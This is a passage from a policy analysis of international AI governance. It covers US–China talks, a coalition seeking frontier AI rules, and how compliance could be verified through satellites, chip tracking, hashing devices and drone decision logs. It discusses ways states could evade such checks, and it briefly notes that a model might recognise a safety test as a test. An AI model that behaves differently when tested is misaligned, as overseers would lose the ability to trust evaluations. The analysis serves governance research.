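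Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. If a person must take part in any military decision, a Harpy that picks its own radar target would break the rule, as would a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. If a person must be involved only in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets. Almost every army already meets the second standard. The first would be stricter than anything the United States has accepted in the CCW, where it was opposing new legal limits that same week. If the two leaders settled on a meaning at all, it was therefore much more likely the second.

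An understanding of this kind still has some value, because it gives officials on both sides a sentence to quote when they ask for proper talks and makes it awkward for either government to announce a fully automatic command system. But an understanding without a published text is hard to rely on. Either government can later deny agreeing to a particular interpretation, and other countries can't tell whether the understanding has been broken.

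The United States and China kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI for global competition.

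Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce there, so AI may get little of their time. The clearest sign of progress would be a definition of an incident or a Chinese statement on Shenzhen.

### A coalition or a deal between two

Governments that want rules for frontier AI are now pursuing them in two ways. Norway, Finland, France, Canada and others are gathering support from other countries for common principles, while the United States and China are talking to each other.

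The coalition has put more in writing and has plans for next year. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 the same year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). But few members have a developer near the frontier, and those developers, such as France's Mistral, trail the American and Chinese leaders. Countries that ban a weapon at least change their own armies, but these countries have very little frontier development to restrain, so they have to influence companies elsewhere.

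Coalition countries can best influence developers through access to their markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles in order to sell. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in coalition countries. Leaving would cost it $10 billion a year, so it would probably accept an outside test that cost $50 million and delayed its release there by a month. Under a limit on training, however, the developer would lose sales everywhere and perhaps its lead, so it might leave the market or offer an older model there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU because of uncertainty about European rules, but carried on as before elsewhere.

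The coalition also has some control over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. Withholding the machines and materials would hurt frontier developers far more than losing the Norwegian market. It would also provoke the United States, which has already threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. The Paris Call doesn't suggest doing this.

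A deal between Washington and Beijing could slow the development of the most capable models or stop it at a certain level, which the coalition can't do. It would bind the governments with direct power over most frontier developers. But it depends on two leaders who distrust each other and might trade it away for something else, such as access to chips. It could also ignore everyone else's interests. For example, a limit that protected American and Chinese computer networks might do nothing to protect a bank in Barbados.

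The coalition is therefore the better route to common tests, incident reports and help for countries without their own experts. It can start on these without the two leading states, and companies that already sell in its markets have a reason to cooperate. Limits on training require the United States and China to take part, but the coalition could help them by defining a serious incident and trying the definition among its own members. The two governments could then adopt it for a channel that currently has no rules for when to use it.

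## Whether compliance could be verified

States seldom agree to stop an arms race, even though it costs both sides money and often leaves neither safer. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. States refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

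Supporters and opponents of binding AI rules disagree most often about whether anyone could verify compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. A government that could verify whether China had paused would have less reason to hesitate.

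### How much checking a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Suppose a secret programme costs 1 a year and has a one in ten chance each year of producing a weapon worth 60. A year of cheating is then worth 60 × 0.1 − 1 = 5, before counting the risk of losing the deal's benefits, which are worth 10. The cheating state loses those benefits if the other state detects the programme before it succeeds, or if it does succeed, because the model assumes that a finished weapon can't stay secret.

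Let *t* be the chance of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Ignoring the discount on future gains, the expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*), which outweighs the gain once *t* reaches about 44%. If spies and satellites alone can achieve that, the two states can sign without inspections. If they achieve only 20%, inspectors have to make up the difference, and the deal must also ensure that what the inspectors learn doesn't help their government so much that it would do better to attack.

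Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how little it had in its stores. In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead used a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing details of other missiles.

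Iraq shows how the trade-off can end in war. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq no longer had any such weapons programmes. Historians can dispute each government's motives, but the three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

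A large AI data centre, like a battleship, is huge, slow to build and hard to hide. But its chips can train either permitted or forbidden models, much as an aircraft factory can build civilian or military planes, and nobody outside the data centre can tell which kind of model is being trained.

### Counting chips and buildings

Most proposals for checking frontier AI start with chips because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

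The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the memory they need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Huawei's chips need separate treatment because only China can open Chinese factories to inspectors, though outsiders can still estimate how many there are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

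The next step is to find the buildings. AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment is visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this to measure a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw.
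2. They set aside one group of buildings that looked nearly identical to the others but had few cooling towers. The remaining four could supply 286 megawatts to their computers.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour over a tower and the coloured blur that a turning fan leaves in an image. Three of the four buildings were running.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks.

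The result was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit for comparing computing capacity. Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for that site, which lowers the figure to 5.5%.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 for Horinger. TechSpot reports that Epoch's researchers warned that estimates based on cooling can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Such errors hardly matter when one site is many times larger than the other, but they would matter a great deal under a treaty that set a common ceiling. With the same relative error, a site that appeared to hold 100,000 chips might hold 44,000 or 174,000.

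Satellite images also give other governments early warning of new data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* record shows that the land was cleared in October 2023, twenty months before the first building opened in June 2025. Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, and by September 2026 its *AI data centers* project covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. A government with spy satellites can presumably do better than a research group using commercial images and public records.

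But Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable only for finding sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than ten months. A site just below the size that satellites can reliably find could therefore train a model that current law treats as potentially dangerous.

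### Proving what the chips did

A government that has found every large data centre still doesn't know what the chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check, which later researchers have built on. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then sample chips at random and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the declared run produces the saved snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

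Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of a site's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however large the site is. Inspectors also don't need to read the model or its data, because they can work with hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Nobody can recover a file's contents from its hash, but the slightest change to the file produces a different hash, so a developer that has handed over hashes can't later alter its records undetected.

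Shavit's snapshots are reliable only if the chip reports accurately, and rival governments have little reason to trust each other's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

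Recent work has therefore moved towards devices outside the chip. Cankaya and colleagues designed one that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. Simple optical splitters send each side a copy of the signal, so neither has to trust the other's processor. The device also rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide data, such as its exact timing. This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through those cables unnoticed, though it would not stop the training run itself.

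Someone must still compare the hashes with the real data, which the developer won't show to a foreign inspector. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both states help to build and guard. The developer's files would go in, an agreed program would check them against the rules, and only the verdict would come out. Like the 1987 missile sensor, the centre would let inspectors check compliance without seeing secret details.

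*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into six layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Three of the layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that somebody will. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%, so whistleblowing would reveal more about an open society than about a closed one.

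The table shows how ready the main methods are. Few costs have been published, so most entries in the last column describe the kind of expense rather than the amount.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large sites are, and their rough size | In use now | Small enough for a research group |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Possible now if the few suppliers cooperate | Inspectors at factories and a register of chips |
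| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Hidden sites or false records | Available now, with uncertain results | Small in money, but dangerous for sources |
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are running and how they are connected | As soon as a state lets them in | Exposure of secrets |
| Devices on network cables | Whether a site's traffic matches its records | Designs exist, but large-scale use needs more work | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration device |
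| Power sensors, with repeated samples of the work | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved | Sensors and separate trusted computers |
| Security features inside chips | The most exact record of what a chip did | Some exist, new ones would take several years | Replacing insecure chips |

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verification. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion to build, so a $64 million monitoring system would add 1% to the cost.

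Time is a bigger difficulty. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought a crash programme might cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates come from researchers who want agreements to be possible. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers.

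States that want to verify an agreement quickly could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspections work best for the simplest rules. An inspector can confirm that a hall full of chips is powered off without learning anything about the models stored there, but would need far more intrusive access to check that the chips are training only permitted models. A complete halt at declared sites would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development, although governments are much less likely to agree to a halt.

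### What weakens the approach

As algorithms improve, a violator needs fewer chips. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes a 100-megawatt site today, and better methods cut the requirement by two thirds each year, a violator will need 33 megawatts after one year, 11 after two and less than 4 after three. Satellites cannot reliably find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the requirement shrinks. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones should keep working for longer, because inspectors can follow each chip individually.

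A developer could also split one training run among many sites. Twenty 5-megawatt sites have the same total power as a 100-megawatt data centre, but each is too small for satellites to find reliably. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that splitting a run this way loses little efficiency, so rules have to cover small data centres too. Robert Trager, one of the group, called at the Seoul summit for cloud companies to report to an international body, which could notice when a customer spread a run over several providers and countries. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he accepted that national security might require exceptions. A government could use any such exception to hide a forbidden run.

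Verification is least effective for models that already exist. Shavit points out that people can copy a trained model without leaving a trace, and can run it on consumer graphics cards. Adapting a published model to a harmful purpose also takes far less computing power than training one. Inspectors could monitor only the companies that serve users from large data centres. An agreement on training therefore has to work before a dangerous model exists.

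Baker and colleagues raise the separate problem that inspectors may prove a developer kept to a rule that doesn't make anyone safer. This could happen with a limit on training operations, which are only an indirect measure of a model's ability, or with a test that the model recognises as a test.

### The drone after a software update

Compliance with rules on autonomous weapons is much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would be only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

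A drone that waits for its pilot to mark a target may differ by only a few software files from one that picks its own. An inspector could find that all the drones in a warehouse need a pilot to mark the target, and the army could install different software the next day. Armies often update drone software for good reasons, such as countering new forms of jamming, so most would reject a ban on updates. Drones are also harder to inspect than large data centres because there are far more of them. A country may have a few dozen large data centres but hundreds of thousands of drones.

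The trade-off between verification and security is also sharpest here. An inspector who studies a drone's targeting software learns which shapes it looks for and how to fool it. An enemy with that information could paint its vehicles so the drone doesn't recognize them.

One proposed substitute is to limit the drone's hardware, either by wiring it so that its AI has no access to the trigger or by fitting a processor too weak for full autonomy. Harack and colleagues note that a computer elsewhere could then send the order to fire. The limits would still restrict the weapon, because the drone would need a radio link that the enemy can jam. The weaker processor is less promising, since armies already want capable processors to steer piloted drones over the last stretch of an attack.

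States could instead limit features that anyone can see, as the naval treaties limited the tonnage and guns of battleships. They might cap the number of large armed drones or keep them away from a border. But such limits restrict piloted drones as much as autonomous ones, and small drones also have civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. A rule that kept all armed drones, piloted or autonomous, fifty kilometres from a rival's fleet would be fairly easy to check and would reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not protect civilians in a war that had already begun.

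The most developed substitute is a log of human decisions. Whenever an operator approved a strike, the system would record the time, the operator's identity and the picture on the screen. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, and the army would regularly give the latest hash to a neutral body. Years later, investigators could ask to see the entries for a particular attack, and the army could not have altered them without detection. Harack and colleagues think this needs no speculative technology, though long missions might produce more data than a drone can store.

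Such a log would reveal if an army changed its records afterwards, but not if it entered false information from the start. Software could enter an approval that nobody gave. An officer could also approve every target without looking, and the log would accurately record those approvals. A state could also keep some drones out of the system. Logs are therefore more useful to a government that wants to control its own forces or reassure an ally than to one that wants to detect an enemy's violations.

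Investigation after an attack has similar limits. Wreckage can show who made a drone, which sensors it carried and perhaps whether it had a radio. It might also show which software version was on board, if the drone had a hardware feature that nobody is known to have built yet. It can't show whether a person approved the target. UN investigators in Libya, for example, did not establish which mode the Kargu-2's operators had used.

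### Uranium, nerve gas and germs

Nuclear safeguards are an encouraging precedent for verifying limits on AI training. As Shavit explains, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, just as the same chips can train a safe or a dangerous model. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras in the plants. For plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of about eight kilograms in time, roughly enough for one bomb.

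The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst early failure was in Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb in places they didn't visit. Member states then drew up a protocol giving inspectors more information and wider access. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would risk missing secret work elsewhere in the same way.

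The comparison with nuclear material also fails in two ways. Plutonium theft shows up in the accounts as missing material, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to put their weapons programmes under safeguards. Those five include the United States and China, the countries where an AI agreement would most need inspections. The United States has accepted intrusive inspections in treaties with Moscow, but China has never joined a nuclear arms treaty of that kind.

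Chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites, and the host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. China and the United States have both accepted this, which suggests that routine visits to companies' data centres are at least conceivable. Any member can also demand a visit to a suspicious site at short notice, but members have gone decades without using that right, probably because an accusation is a serious diplomatic step and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

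Investigators have had more success after chemical attacks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2020, inspectors concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. They relied partly on chemical traces, because sarin in the soil proves that somebody used it. Autonomy leaves no similar trace, since a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

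The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The second objection is another case of the transparency–security trade-off. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme came to light largely through scientists who defected, which gives some support for the whistleblower layer, but the exposure took more than fifteen years.

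Training a frontier model today resembles making nuclear material, since both need large, rare equipment. Using a model is more like biology, where a small laboratory is enough, the organisms reproduce and most of the work is legitimate. If the computing power needed for dangerous abilities keeps falling, training will come to resemble biology too. Autonomous weapons are already close to the biological case, and they are also harder to verify because the forbidden version is often an ordinary weapon with different software.

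### Which rules could be checked now

The table gives a rough judgement of what rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check in December 2026. Allies who let each other's experts in could check more.

| Rule | Can a rival check it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every large AI data centre | Largely | Satellites find sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Keep a declared site switched off | Yes, with inspectors | They need no access to models or data |
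| Do not publish the weights of certain models | Yes, but too late | The release is public, though often not reversible |
| Keep training runs below an agreed size | Not reliably | The necessary devices are not in place |
| Test a model before using it | Not reliably | The developer could use a different version from the one it tested |
| Report serious AI incidents | Only if the incident becomes visible | The company and its government may be the only ones who know |
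| Do not supply autonomous weapons to armed groups | Partly | Wreckage can reveal the maker, but not always the supplier or the mode of use |
| Keep armed drones out of an agreed area | Largely | Radar and patrols can detect many of them |
| Have a person approve every strike | No | The evidence is in software and records that the army controls |

Opponents of binding rules are right that compliance with most proposed rules can't be verified today. For limits on AI training, this is mainly a reason to build verification devices soon, since they could exist within a few years if governments paid for them. Verifying human control of weapons is unlikely to get much easier with time.

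Some rules are worth having even if nobody can verify them. This depends mostly on what a state loses if it complies and its rival secretly doesn't. Having a person check each target on a road full of civilians may delay an army by only a few seconds, so that rule can work without inspectors. But an army that gives up drones that can fly through jamming could lose a battle to a rival that secretly kept them.

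An unverifiable rule also works better when states mainly want reassurance, as in the version of the two-state game where neither gains by racing alone. For example, each side of the US–China incident channel wants early warnings, even if it can't be sure of receiving all of them. A long pause in frontier training needs proper verification more than almost any other proposal, because cheating could give a state a decisive lead.

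Rules can also change what happens inside a country. Once a practice is illegal, an engineer can refuse to work on it, a company's lawyers may advise against it, and a whistleblower has something to report. The effect is strongest where courts and newspapers are free, so a rule may constrain a democracy more than an authoritarian rival. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The Soviet weapons programme violated the germ weapons treaty, for example, yet no government today openly claims a right to such weapons.

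That treaty also shows the risk of cheating. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating did not leave it defenceless. A state that relied on an unverified limit on frontier AI might have no such protection. It could reduce the danger by agreeing only to limits it could quickly abandon, and by continuing to research defences while it complied.
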